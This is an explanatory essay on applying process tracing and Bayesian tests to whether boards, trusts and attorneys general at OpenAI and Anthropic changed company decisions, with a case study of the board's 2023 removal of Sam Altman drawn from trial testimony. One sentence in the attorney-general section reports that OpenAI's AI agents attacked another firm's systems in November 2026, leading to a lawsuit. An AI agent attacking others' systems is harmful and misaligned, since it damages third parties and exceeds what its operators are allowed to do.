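# Process tracing of decisions that AI developers' governance bodies changed

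## Which bodies can overrule an AI developer, and what counts as intervening

Some companies that build advanced AI systems answer to a body with formal power over their management. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a nonprofit board above its business, and two state attorneys general supervise the nonprofit's assets. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has a trust that elects most of its directors. Such a governance body (a board, a board committee, a trust or a public official) exists to hold the company to a public purpose when that purpose conflicts with commercial interest.

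It is harder to find out whether an AI developer's governance body has changed a decision than to find out what its charter permits. Boards deliberate in private, and companies announce outcomes without the arguments behind them. When a launch slips by two months, outsiders can't tell whether directors or a software fault delayed it. Process tracing, a method from political science, examines a single case in detail. The investigator reconstructs who proposed what, who objected and what changed, then checks for the evidence expected under each rival explanation. To do this, the investigator must know which bodies can overrule management and what a body must have done to count as having changed the outcome.

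### OpenAI's nonprofit board and its safety committee

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Since October 2025 its business has been a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, alone appoints the PBC's directors and can remove them, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The two boards may share members.

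The nonprofit's board handles safety through its Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Descriptions of the SSC's powers differ between documents, so a claim about what it could have done depends on the date. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the SSC would become an independent oversight committee under Zico Kolter, head of the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Company leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with any safety concerns.

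OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy that ties a model's capability levels to required safeguards, uses more reserved wording. It gives the SSC "visibility into processes" and lets it review decisions and demand reports, but gives the board the power to reverse a decision. OpenAI's commitments to Delaware six months later went further than both texts. They allow the SSC itself to require safeguards, up to halting a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was working on another version of the framework in August 2026.

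### Why an attorney general has a say

An attorney general is a US state's chief legal officer. A charity holds its assets for a purpose and, unlike a business, has no owners who can sue when managers misuse its money. The people it should benefit are often too many, or too loosely defined, to go to court themselves, so state law gives the task to the attorney general. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, whom the Delaware Department of Justice describes in OpenAI's case as "all of humanity". Delaware has this role because OpenAI incorporated there, and California has one because the company keeps its headquarters there. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said his office had secured concessions to ensure that charitable assets serve their intended purpose.

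This authority covers the charity's assets, its control over the business and its loyalty to its mission. It does not give either official a vote on whether OpenAI releases a model. Attorneys general also have a separate power to enforce ordinary law. In November 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents attacked another firm's systems, the California Attorney General sued the company under unfair-competition and nuisance statutes in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. California could sue a company that is not controlled by a charity, such as Anthropic, on the same grounds, but neither state has the authority over Anthropic that charity law gives it over OpenAI.

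### Anthropic's Trust and board

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust) holds Class T stock, which carries no economic rights but lets it elect directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* described five trustees with no financial interest in the company, whose right to elect directors would phase in as time passed and the company raised money. By the time Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) for its stock-market listing, the Trust could elect and remove a majority of the authorised board.

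*Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), counted seven board seats in early October 2026. Four belonged to the Trust, but one of those was empty. On that count, the Trust's directors held three of the six occupied seats, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could break ties. He and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, both sit on the board, so a decision by the board is not necessarily a decision against management.

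The Trust has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit explained in *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, but it can change the directors, who would then have to act. Its other entitlements are weaker. It receives advance notice of certain key board actions, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), and Anthropic says the Trust advises the board and leadership on benefits and risks. In October 2026 the members of the board's safety and risk committee were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Both hold Trust seats.

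The S-1 counterbalances the Trust's power by giving a company owned by the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of every director the Trust does not choose. In the newsletter commentary *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the Trust.

### Committees that advise management

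OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of company leaders who review each release that falls under the Preparedness Framework and recommend what to do. It is easy to confuse with OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) but has none of that committee's independence. "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, appoints the group's members for one-year terms, picks the chair and makes every final decision. Leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot, in OpenAI's word, "filibuster".

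If the group persuades the chief executive to hold a model back, management has changed its own decision and no governance body has overruled anyone. Persuasion may well be better safety practice than a fight with the board. A company post that credits "our safety committee" could refer to either persuasion or overruling.

### What counts as an intervention

An intervention is an act by a governance body that makes a decision differ from what management would otherwise have done. To claim that one occurred, a researcher has to show that management had a plan, that the body acted, and that the outcome departed from the plan because of the act.

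People tend to skip establishing what management planned. The relevant plan is the one management still held on the day the body acted, which may differ from what it announced months earlier. A company that expects to bargain may also open by asking for more than it wants, so its later "concession" gives up little. The causal link is usually the hardest part to prove, since a committee can object and a product can change without the objection having caused the change.

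Interventions differ in how they affect a plan. A veto ends it, as OpenAI's board could do by reversing a decision under the Preparedness Framework. A delay changes only the plan's date, and is hard to attribute to a governance body because launches slip for many ordinary reasons. An imposed condition lets the plan proceed in altered form, as with Delaware's clearance of the OpenAI restructuring. Conditions tend to leave good evidence because someone has to write down the terms. Removing an executive, as OpenAI's board did with Sam Altman in November 2023, changes who makes the decisions.

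Which of these tools a body has affects how likely it is to intervene. Directors who can only dismiss the chief executive will seldom do so over one product. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, one commentator welcomed the board's explicit right to overrule management under the first version of the framework, because it gave directors options other than firing the chief executive. Anthropic's Trust is worse placed, since its main hard power is to replace the people who could replace the chief executive.

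Anticipated reaction is a borderline case, in which management drops or softens a plan because it expects the body to object, so the record contains no objection. This is an effect of governance but not, strictly, an intervention, because the body influenced the decision without acting.

Much of the published language about these bodies describes weaker kinds of involvement. In some cases, the body is only informed. The Trust gets advance notice of certain board actions, and Delaware's attorney general gets advance notice of significant changes in OpenAI's governance. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document on how the company meets Californian and European rules, staff present material updates to the SSC "for oversight", with no mention of a vote. Consultation goes a little further because the body gives a view, but management can ignore it.

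Vague verbs make it hard to tell how involved a governance body was in a decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company's determinations about whether protections suffice "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the SSC. That sentence doesn't show whether the SSC looked at a particular model or raised an objection.

Approval comes closer to intervention, since a body that can approve a plan can presumably reject it. In 2024 OpenAI promised that the SSC would approve the company's integrated safety framework. But a body changes management's plan only if it rejects the plan or approves it on conditions that management would not have chosen.

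A governance body can have the power to overrule management without ever using it. On the day the two states cleared OpenAI's restructuring, Robert Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence of it ever imposing its values on the business (*OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, The Philadelphia Inquirer). That lack of evidence isn't enough to show that the control is illusory, since directors who agree with management have nothing to overrule, and when they disagree the public may never hear of it. Weissman is right, however, to put the burden of proof on those who say the control is real, because a charter clause shows only that a body could have acted. Using a power doesn't guarantee an effect either. When the Trust elects a director, it exercises its main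 power, but no management decision changes until that director acts.

### One late launch, told several ways

In a hypothetical example, a developer plans to launch a model on 10 March but launches it on 12 May. The safety committee of its board met on 3 March. On launch day, the company announces that it is releasing the model "following review by our safety committee".

Suppose that on 2 March the chief executive confirmed the March launch date to the sales staff. The next day the committee refused to allow the launch until the company had tested whether the model could help someone break into computer networks, and the tests ran into May. This counts as an intervention, specifically a conditional delay, because the company still planned to launch in March when the committee acted and nothing else was blocking the launch.

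In another version of this case, engineers find a fault in the last week of February. The repair will take until May, and the chief executive tells them to take the time. The committee, unaware of the fault, meets on 3 March and orders the same tests, which finish in April, before the repair is done. The launch is late, but the committee's order does not cause the delay, because the repair would hold the launch until May anyway.

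If management itself moves a date to fit a partner's product, and the committee approves the new date in ten minutes, the approval is a formality.

The company's announcement is true in every one of these histories, so it is no help in choosing between them. The message of 2 March or the engineers' fault report could help. A real delay may also have more than one cause. If the repair alone would have pushed the launch to mid-April, the committee caused only the last four weeks of the two-month delay.

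### Why comparing companies does not settle the question

There are too few AI developers to establish, by comparing them, whether those with strong governance bodies behave more cautiously. Suppose two of four companies have a strong body, and two of the four hold back a model in a given year. Even if the two facts were unrelated, the companies with strong bodies would be exactly the ones that held back one time in six, and that match is the best result such a comparison can give. It still would not isolate the effect of legal form, because the companies also differ in their founders, investors, products and finances. Founders who worry about safety are more likely to set up a restraining body, and might have held the model back without one. The companies are also hard to classify by legal form. OpenAI and Anthropic both now run their businesses as Delaware PBCs but have very different arrangements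 for choosing directors, and OpenAI changed its form partway through the period of interest. Process tracing can examine a single case to establish whether a particular body changed a particular decision. One well-proved instance is enough to refute the claim that a body is purely ornamental, though it cannot show how often the body acts or whether the same structure would work at another company. To judge how well proved an instance is, process tracers use four tests that sort evidence by how far it separates one explanation from its rivals.

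## How process tracing tests whether a body changed a decision

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera described and named the four tests in 1997. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, sorts them by whether a claim must pass the test to survive and whether passing establishes the claim. A claim must pass a hoop test to survive, but passing does not establish it. Passing a smoking-gun test establishes a claim, though a true claim may fail. Passing a doubly decisive test is both necessary and sufficient, and passing a straw-in-the-wind test is neither.

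### What each test does to a claim

Suppose someone claims that a safety committee of a developer's board delayed the launch of a model. The hoop test comes first because it takes little work and can rule the claim out. To have caused the delay, the committee must have met or conferred before the date moved. If its members first heard of the launch a week after management had postponed it, the claim is false. If they did confer beforehand, the claim remains possible but is only slightly better supported, since committees meet before many decisions that they don't affect.

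Mahoney (2012), in *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences*, argues that passing a hoop test supports a claim more when the test is harder to pass. He measures difficulty by how rare the required condition is in general. A committee that meets every fortnight will have met shortly before almost any decision, so the meeting gives very little support to the claim that the committee changed the decision. An emergency meeting on a Sunday, two days before the date moved, is unusual enough to give the claim real support.

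Minutes that record a vote against management's launch date are smoking-gun evidence, because a company secretary is very unlikely to write down a vote that never happened. Failing to find such minutes weakens the claim but doesn't refute it, since directors can object by telephone and companies seldom publish their minutes. Mahoney adds that a missing smoking gun counts for more where that kind of evidence is normally present. For example, if a court obtained three years of complete minutes from a board that recorded every vote, the absence of a vote against the launch date would count heavily against the claim.

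A company blog post saying that the committee "reviewed" the model is a straw in the wind, as is a launch delay in the week of a committee meeting. One such fact is weak evidence that the committee changed the decision, but several together can be substantial evidence.

A doubly decisive test would show that the committee caused the delay and that nothing else did. The evidence might come close if the chief executive had written to the release team that the model was ready, that no customer or official had asked for a change, and that the launch was delayed only because the committee had refused it. Collier notes that such tests are rare in social science. Researchers more often reach the same result by combining weaker tests.

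His example of such a combination is the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a racehorse disappears and its trainer, John Straker, dies of a blow that shattered his head. One suspect, Fitzroy Simpson, had been lurking around the stable. He is cleared because someone drugged the stable boy with opium in his curried mutton, and only a member of Straker's household could have done that. Straker could not have struck himself so hard, which leaves the horse. The evidence against the horse is mostly circumstantial: a dress bill that suggests Straker needed money, a surgical knife for laming the animal, and the force of the blow.

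Holmes relies mainly on elimination, which works only if his list of suspects is complete. Similarly, a researcher studying a board who overlooks a rival explanation may credit the board with changing a decision only because every other explanation they considered has been ruled out.

### An act and its effect

Mahoney separates three things a researcher has to establish: that the supposed cause happened, that the outcome happened, and that the first caused the second. Minutes of a vote are excellent evidence that a committee acted but weaker evidence that its action changed the outcome, since something else, such as a software fault, may have held the model back anyway.

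Mahoney connects an act with its effect by looking for a step between them that is easier to link to each than they are to link directly. Suppose a launch scheduled for 10 March was delayed, and the release team would have gone ahead unless someone told it to stop. The delay then required an instruction to stop. If the chief executive gave that instruction only because the committee had refused the launch, the delay also required the refusal. The argument fails if a fault would have stopped the launch by itself, because the delay would then have happened without any instruction.

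Each of these steps relies on a generalisation about how organisations behave. "A committee cannot object to a plan it has never heard of" is close to a truism, which makes it a good basis for a hoop test, while "boards write down their objections" is much less reliable. Mahoney warns that a mistaken generalisation can be devastating for a researcher's conclusion. He also observes that the most dependable generalisations often concern events close together in time. A record of what the chief executive did the morning after a committee meeting is therefore likely to be more useful than a general account of the board's influence over a year.

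Causes also have side effects that a researcher can look for. Holmes noticed lame sheep near the stable and inferred that Straker had practised on them before trying to injure the horse. The sheep played no part in Straker's death, but they made Holmes's account of it more plausible. If a committee ordered extra tests on a model, arranging them may have left a contract with a testing firm or an item on the next meeting's agenda. Collier regards such traces as generally no more than straws in the wind. Outsiders may be able to obtain them more easily than the minutes.

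### Putting numbers on belief

The four tests sort evidence into types, but evidence varies by degree. In a 2019 addendum, Collier calls his article an initial framing and recommends supplementing it with Bayesian tools. He credits Macartan Humphreys and Alan Jacobs with a method that replaces his two yes-or-no questions with continuous scales.

Bayesian reasoning starts from a prior, the probability a researcher gives a claim before seeing a particular piece of evidence. The odds of the claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The evidence enters through the likelihood ratio: how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. The rule for updating is:

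Posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a researcher gives a probability of 0.2 to the claim that a committee changed a launch decision. The prior odds are 0.2 divided by 0.8, or 0.25. The company then publishes a post saying that the committee "reviewed" the model. The researcher thinks the company would publish such a post with probability 0.9 if the committee changed the decision and 0.8 if it did not. The likelihood ratio is 1.125, the posterior odds are about 0.28, and the probability rises from 0.20 to about 0.22.

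Suppose that, instead of the post, the researcher obtains minutes of a vote to hold the release. Such minutes would probably stay hidden even if the claim were true, so the researcher puts the chance of finding them at 0.3. If the claim were false, the chance would be 0.01. The likelihood ratio is 30, the posterior odds are 7.5, and the probability that the claim is true rises to about 0.88.

The minutes are less likely to appear than the blog post, whether or not the claim is true. But they are far better evidence, because they are thirty times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. The table adds invented figures for the other two tests and uses a prior of 0.2 in every row.

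| Test | Observation | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if the claim is false | Belief if found | Belief if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Blog post says the committee "reviewed" the model | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Hoop | Committee met before the date moved | 0.98 | 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Smoking gun | Minutes of a vote to hold the release | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.15 |
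| Doubly decisive | With full access to correspondence, a message naming the committee's refusal as the only obstacle | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.01 |

One result in the table does not fit the typology neatly. If the company publishes no post, belief falls to 0.11, lower than when the minutes are missing. On these figures, a company nearly always mentions its committee after a real intervention, so its silence is weak evidence against one, and the blog post works a little like a hoop test. Collier allows for this when he calls his distinctions a "useful heuristic" that researchers should not take rigidly.

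Strong evidence also brings people with different priors closer together. If a sceptic starts with a probability of 0.1 and a believer with 0.5, the blog post would move them to about 0.11 and 0.53, leaving them about as far apart as before. The minutes would instead move them to about 0.77 and 0.97, so both would think the claim more likely true than false.

### The rival explanations

When an AI developer delays, limits or drops a plan, the same few rivals compete with the claim that a governance body was responsible.

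The possibility that management chose the change itself is usually the hardest rival explanation to rule out, because executives and directors may read the same safety evaluations and independently reach the same view. A proposal from the chief executive to postpone the launch, dated before the committee met, would support this explanation. A record of executives still arguing for the original date at the meeting would count strongly against it. However, an executive may propose a delay because they expect the committee to refuse the original date, so a proposal that looks voluntary may still reflect the committee's influence (anticipated reaction).

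Government officials may ask a developer to test, restrict or withhold a model. Their request may leave a letter or a public statement, and other developers may receive similar requests at about the same time. If the company restricts exactly the uses that officials named, while the committee had asked for something else, the officials' request explains the restriction better than the committee's does. Outsiders can seldom rule out a confidential request completely.

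Commercial and technical causes of delay include software faults, shortages of computing capacity, a partner's timetable and a wish to avoid a competitor's launch date. When a delay ended can help identify its cause as much as when it began. If a model ships on the day engineers finish a repair, while the committee's tests are still incomplete, the repair probably held up the release. The committee is the better explanation if engineers finished the repair weeks earlier and the model shipped when the tests were complete.

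Staff and public pressure includes resignations, open letters, customer complaints and hostile press coverage. The order of events matters because pressure may lead management to change its decision before the board does anything. Pressure may also work through the board, when directors act because employees have come to them. In that case, it helps explain the board's intervention and is not a rival explanation for the changed decision.

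The last example shows the risk of assuming that every other explanation is incompatible with the claim. Zaks (2017) argues in *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)* that existing guidance on process tracing deals only with mutually exclusive explanations, which are "exceedingly rare" in social science. She reanalysed a well-known study of the Fashoda crisis, an 1898 confrontation between Britain and France, and found that the same evidence could support new and sometimes contradictory conclusions if the explanations were related in other ways.

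Collier's *Teaching Process Tracing* (2011), a companion set of exercises, defines three of the relationships Zaks identified. Two explanations are mutually exclusive if accepting one means rejecting the other. They are coincident if each contributes independently to the outcome, so evidence for one does not test the other. They are congruent if they interact to produce the outcome together.

Explanations of a single cancelled launch can be mutually exclusive, coincident or congruent. "Management cancelled the launch before the committee knew about it" and "the committee made management cancel the launch" are mutually exclusive, and a researcher could use a reliable date to decide between them. A committee's refusal and a software fault are coincident, so proof of the refusal is not evidence for or against the fault. A government warning and a committee's refusal are congruent if the committee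 would not have refused without the warning and management would have ignored the warning without the refusal.

Whether the committee's refusal counts as an intervention depends on how it relates to other possible causes of the delay. The refusal does not count if a fault that occurred at the same time would have caused the whole delay anyway. It counts if the delay required both the refusal and a government warning, though the committee then deserves only part of the credit.

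### Objections and replies

Critics can fairly complain that researchers choose the type of test after seeing the evidence. In Collier's own example, the surgical knife in "Silver Blaze" is a smoking gun proving that Straker meant to harm the horse if it is exceptionally odd, but a straw in the wind if it is only somewhat unusual. A researcher who wants to believe that a board is powerful could similarly treat a routine meeting as a smoking gun.

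A likelihood ratio does not depend on when the researcher found the evidence. Collier's addendum cites work by Tasha Fairfield and Andrew Charman that uses Bayesian reasoning to justify moving back and forth between evidence and hypotheses. But a person who already knows what the minutes contain may misjudge how surprising the contents are, so writing down the expected traces before looking is a better safeguard. TASO's *Process tracing*, a briefing from a British centre for evidence on higher education, says that the more a researcher alters a hypothesis to accommodate contrary evidence, the more important it is to derive and test new predictions, as a guard against "just so" stories.

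The probabilities are also subjective, because nobody has a large enough sample of committee votes to calculate how often such minutes would appear if the claim were false. The result is sensitive to that figure. If committees sometimes vote to hold a release that a fault would have held anyway, the right figure might be 0.05 instead of 0.01. The likelihood ratio would then drop from 30 to 6, and the minutes would raise belief to 0.60 instead of 0.88. Doubling the probability that the minutes would appear if the claim were true, from 0.3 to 0.6, would raise the result only from 0.88 to 0.94.

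This sensitivity is a reason to write the numbers down, because two people can then see exactly where they disagree. In this example, finding out how often committees order delays that would have happened anyway would help them more than arguing about how often minutes leak. The sensitivity is also a reason not to publish a verdict of "88 per cent" on a real company. For most real cases, the evidence supports no more than a verbal judgement with an explicit comparison of the two probabilities.

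Dependent sources cause a larger error that is easier to miss. Mahoney points out that a false hypothesis might pass one weak test by luck but is unlikely to pass many. This holds only if the tests are independent. Suppose three newspapers report that a committee objected to a launch, and each report has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the reporters used separate sources, the ratios multiply to 27 and raise a prior of 0.2 to 0.87. If all three spoke to the same former employee, their reports count as one with a ratio of 3, which raises the prior only to 0.43. A company's blog post, its system card and an interview with its chief executive may also all repeat a sentence that the communications staff wrote.

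Rohlfing (2014) objects to the doubly decisive test and calls its standard reading "misleading". On that reading, evidence that confirms one explanation automatically eliminates the others. Rohlfing argues that evidence predicted by only one explanation may still be consistent with the others. For example, only the committee explanation predicts minutes of a vote to hold a release, but an official could also have telephoned the chief executive that afternoon to ask for the same thing. To rule out the official's request, a researcher needs evidence about the request. The objection is sound, so each serious rival explanation needs its own test unless it is incompatible with the explanation the evidence confirms.

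Researchers also disagree about what decision-makers' stated reasons can show. Collier describes an argument over Nina Tannenwald's research, which attributes the United States' non-use of nuclear weapons after the Second World War partly to a moral taboo among policymakers. Nathaniel Beck dismissed the study because he doubted that policymakers' statements could reveal the causes of their decisions. He considered what they said an interesting subject, but for a different study. Collier and two colleagues strongly disagreed.

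Beck's doubt applies especially to AI developers, which have commercial and legal reasons to present their boards as active. Some statements are still useful evidence. Collier's exercise directs students to officials who opposed the taboo and complained about it, and who had less reason to invent it. Similarly, an executive's private complaint that the committee cost the company a quarter's sales is better evidence of the committee's power than a press release praising its rigour.

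### A checklist for a single case

Collier suggests starting with a narrative or timeline before choosing tests. Once a researcher has the timeline, six checks cover most of the possible errors in a claim that a governance body changed a decision.

1. Prior plan: find what management intended on the day the body acted, preferably in a document from that time.
2. Act: identify something specific that the body did beyond reviewing or being consulted, such as a vote, an order, a signed condition or a dismissal.
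3. Timing: check that the body acted before the decision changed. This is a hoop test, and a claim that fails it is finished unless the dates are wrong.
4. Stated reason: note who gave the reason, whether under oath, and whether it served the speaker's interests.
5. Rivals: test management's own choice, a government request, a commercial or technical delay, and staff or public pressure separately. Ask of each whether it could be true alongside the claim, and whether it would have produced the same outcome alone.
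6. Independence of sources: trace each account back to the person or document it came from, and count accounts with a common origin once.

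## Sworn testimony on the OpenAI board's removal of Sam Altman

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI announced that its board had fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. He was reinstated five days later, and three of the four directors who had voted him out lost their seats. The most detailed evidence about those days comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and later started a competitor, xAI. Musk accused Altman and others of abandoning the charity he had helped to fund. A federal jury in Oakland, California, heard the case in April and May 2026 and rejected it (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

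Musk's lawyers questioned many witnesses about the firing to try to show that Altman was untrustworthy. Some testified in court, and others appeared only in depositions, which are sworn testimony that lawyers record before a trial. The jury also saw text messages from November 2023, which have the advantage that the senders were not yet preparing for this trial.

Nobody disputes that the board acted against its chief executive's wishes, so the evidence is needed to establish why the directors removed him and why they then took him back.

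### From a private complaint to a vote

In early November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members. Three were executives: Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were independent: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

Toner said in a video deposition shown to the jury that one starting point for the removal was when Sutskever confided his concerns about Altman, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman makes a high-stakes appearance in his court bout* (2026). Sutskever testified live on 11 May and confirmed that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof of alleged Altman dishonesty* (2026).

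In his October 2025 deposition, Sutskever described something looser than the year-long investigation that headline suggests. He said "planning" was the wrong word, because removing Altman was not feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Several directors then left in quick succession, which changed the board's balance. After Sutskever talked to the independent directors, one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots.

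Sutskever responded with a 52-page memo. On its first page he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it only to the three independent directors, and used a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to end the discussions. Most, and possibly all, of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

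Murati's role is less clear. *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among top executives* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that in a deposition played in court on 6 May, she said Altman told different people opposite things and at times deceived her. She also said she had wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. The Verge introduced Field's article, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, with a line saying that her documents "mostly confuse her own story". According to an unsigned summary of that article, Toner testified that Murati and Sutskever had supplied the documentation behind the decision, and other evidence shows that Murati privately supported the removal while discussing Altman's possible return with him.

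On 16 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley signed the document terminating Altman, according to AIChief's *Mira Murati's Deposition* (2026), a rewrite of The Verge's reporting. The board had six members, and Altman and Brockman were presumably opposed, so the three independent directors needed Sutskever's vote for a majority. The company announced the decision the next day, saying Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", and named Murati interim chief executive (Fortune, 2023).

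### Five days in November

Over the weekend, the directors looked for a way to run the company without Altman. Sutskever testified live that they met with Anthropic about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He was "not excited" about it. In his deposition, he recalled that the other directors were more supportive and said the proposal quickly failed because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

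Opposition grew inside the company. McCauley said in her deposition that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to tell them there had been an "evil coup", according to Bay City News (2026). Her testimony is direct evidence of what the directors believed they were facing, though it is second-hand on what Altman said in those calls. Lawyers also showed the jury a text exchange in which Altman asked Murati whether things were moving "directionally good or bad" and she answered, "Sam this is very bad."

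Sutskever described a meeting that weekend at which executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. He recalled Toner replying that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever disagreed. He said in his deposition that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that these were not such circumstances.

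The board replaced Murati with another interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then offered to hire Altman, Brockman and other staff into a new subsidiary. More than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* that by the morning of Monday 20 November, Sutskever was saying publicly that he "deeply regrets" his role and threatening to quit unless the board resigned.

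Meanwhile, Altman was negotiating the terms of a return. Field describes text messages in which Altman and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, rejected a "configuration" that D'Angelo had put forward and referred to a "plan b". The parties reached an agreement later that week. Sutskever voted to reinstate Altman, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their board seats. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a software executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him.

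### What moved the directors

Toner denied that any one incident caused the vote. "A phrase we used was 'a pattern of behavior'," she said, describing dishonesty and resistance to the board's oversight. In her deposition, McCauley explained why such a pattern could lead a board to dismiss a CEO. She had thought OpenAI's nonprofit structure could resist investor pressure, but the directors depended on the company's leaders for information. The directors had "buckets of concerns" about Altman, she said, and "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She said they also increasingly doubted whether they were exercising meaningful oversight of the business, at a time when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise.

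The two accounts fit together. A board can rely on milder measures, such as ordering a safety test or postponing a launch, only if it trusts the chief executive to report honestly on how they went. Once directors lose that trust, replacing the chief executive begins to look like the only measure that would work.

Toner and McCauley have an obvious interest in presenting their most criticised decision as a reasoned one. Their testimony, given more than a year afterwards, could also make the decision seem more orderly than it was. Documents from 2023 help to check for both problems. The company's announcement already gave lack of candour as the reason, but this proves little, because a board hiding its real motive might well choose such a vague phrase. Sutskever's memo is much stronger evidence. He wrote it for three readers and tried to make sure nobody else would see it, so he had little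 reason to invent a cover story. The memo comes close to passing a smoking-gun test, because if the directors had acted on some quite different ground, it would be surprising to find a long private memo about dishonesty that one or more of them had requested and that was delivered before they voted.

However, the memo shows what Sutskever told the directors, and he can only partly establish what persuaded them. The evidence for that comes from Toner and McCauley's testimony, which passes the timing test because Sutskever approached the directors and gave them his memo before the vote.

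Sutskever's own testimony deserves extra weight because he had nothing to gain by telling a jury that OpenAI's chief executive was dishonest. In court he valued his stake in the company at about $7 billion. He also made admissions against himself in his deposition, where he called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

He also admitted that much of the memo was second-hand. He had taken claims about other executives from Murati without asking those executives about them. The memo suggested people for the directors to interview, but he knew of no discussion among the directors about doing so. He said the experience had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

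Where Sutskever was repeating Murati, the two count as one witness to whether Altman lied. This overlap matters less for explaining why the board acted, because directors can fire someone over accusations they believe, whether or not the accusations are accurate. The directors also didn't depend entirely on the memo. Former director Shivon Zilis testified that the board had already objected to learning too little about the launch of ChatGPT a year before.

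#### A struggle for power

One rival explanation, which has real evidence behind it, is that Altman lost a contest for control among people who wanted him gone for their own reasons. Sutskever waited for a friendlier board before he acted. One complaint in his memo concerned his own position. He said Altman had told him and another senior researcher conflicting things about how the company would be run. Toner also had something at stake. In October 2023 she published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at least once supported the idea.

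That last detail also counts against a simple plot, because someone organising a faction to take over OpenAI would be unlikely to begin by supporting the removal of a director whose vote he was about to need. None of the four who voted became chief executive, and the three independent directors had no job in the company to protect or improve. The talks with Anthropic that Sutskever described took place after the vote, and he did not know which side had made the first contact, so his evidence cannot show that a merger was the aim all along.

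The power struggle is better understood as part of the explanation than as a rival to it. In Zaks's terms, the two are probably congruent. Sutskever's grievances help explain why and when the complaint reached the board, and the directors' own distrust of Altman explains why they accepted it. If Sutskever had kept his concerns to himself, the independent directors would have lacked both the memo and the fourth vote, and nobody has shown that they would have found another way to remove Altman.

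#### A single safety dispute

Sutskever objected to Altman's conduct and did not point to a particular technical discovery. Within days of the firing, many people assumed that he had seen some alarming advance, and Musk publicly asked what had scared him enough to want to fire Altman, as Fortune (2023) reported on 25 November. Such a fear ought to appear in Sutskever's private memo, but the parts that lawyers went through with him in his deposition are about lying, retaliation and executives set against one another. Safety was among his reasons, since he said in court that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe artificial general intelligence.

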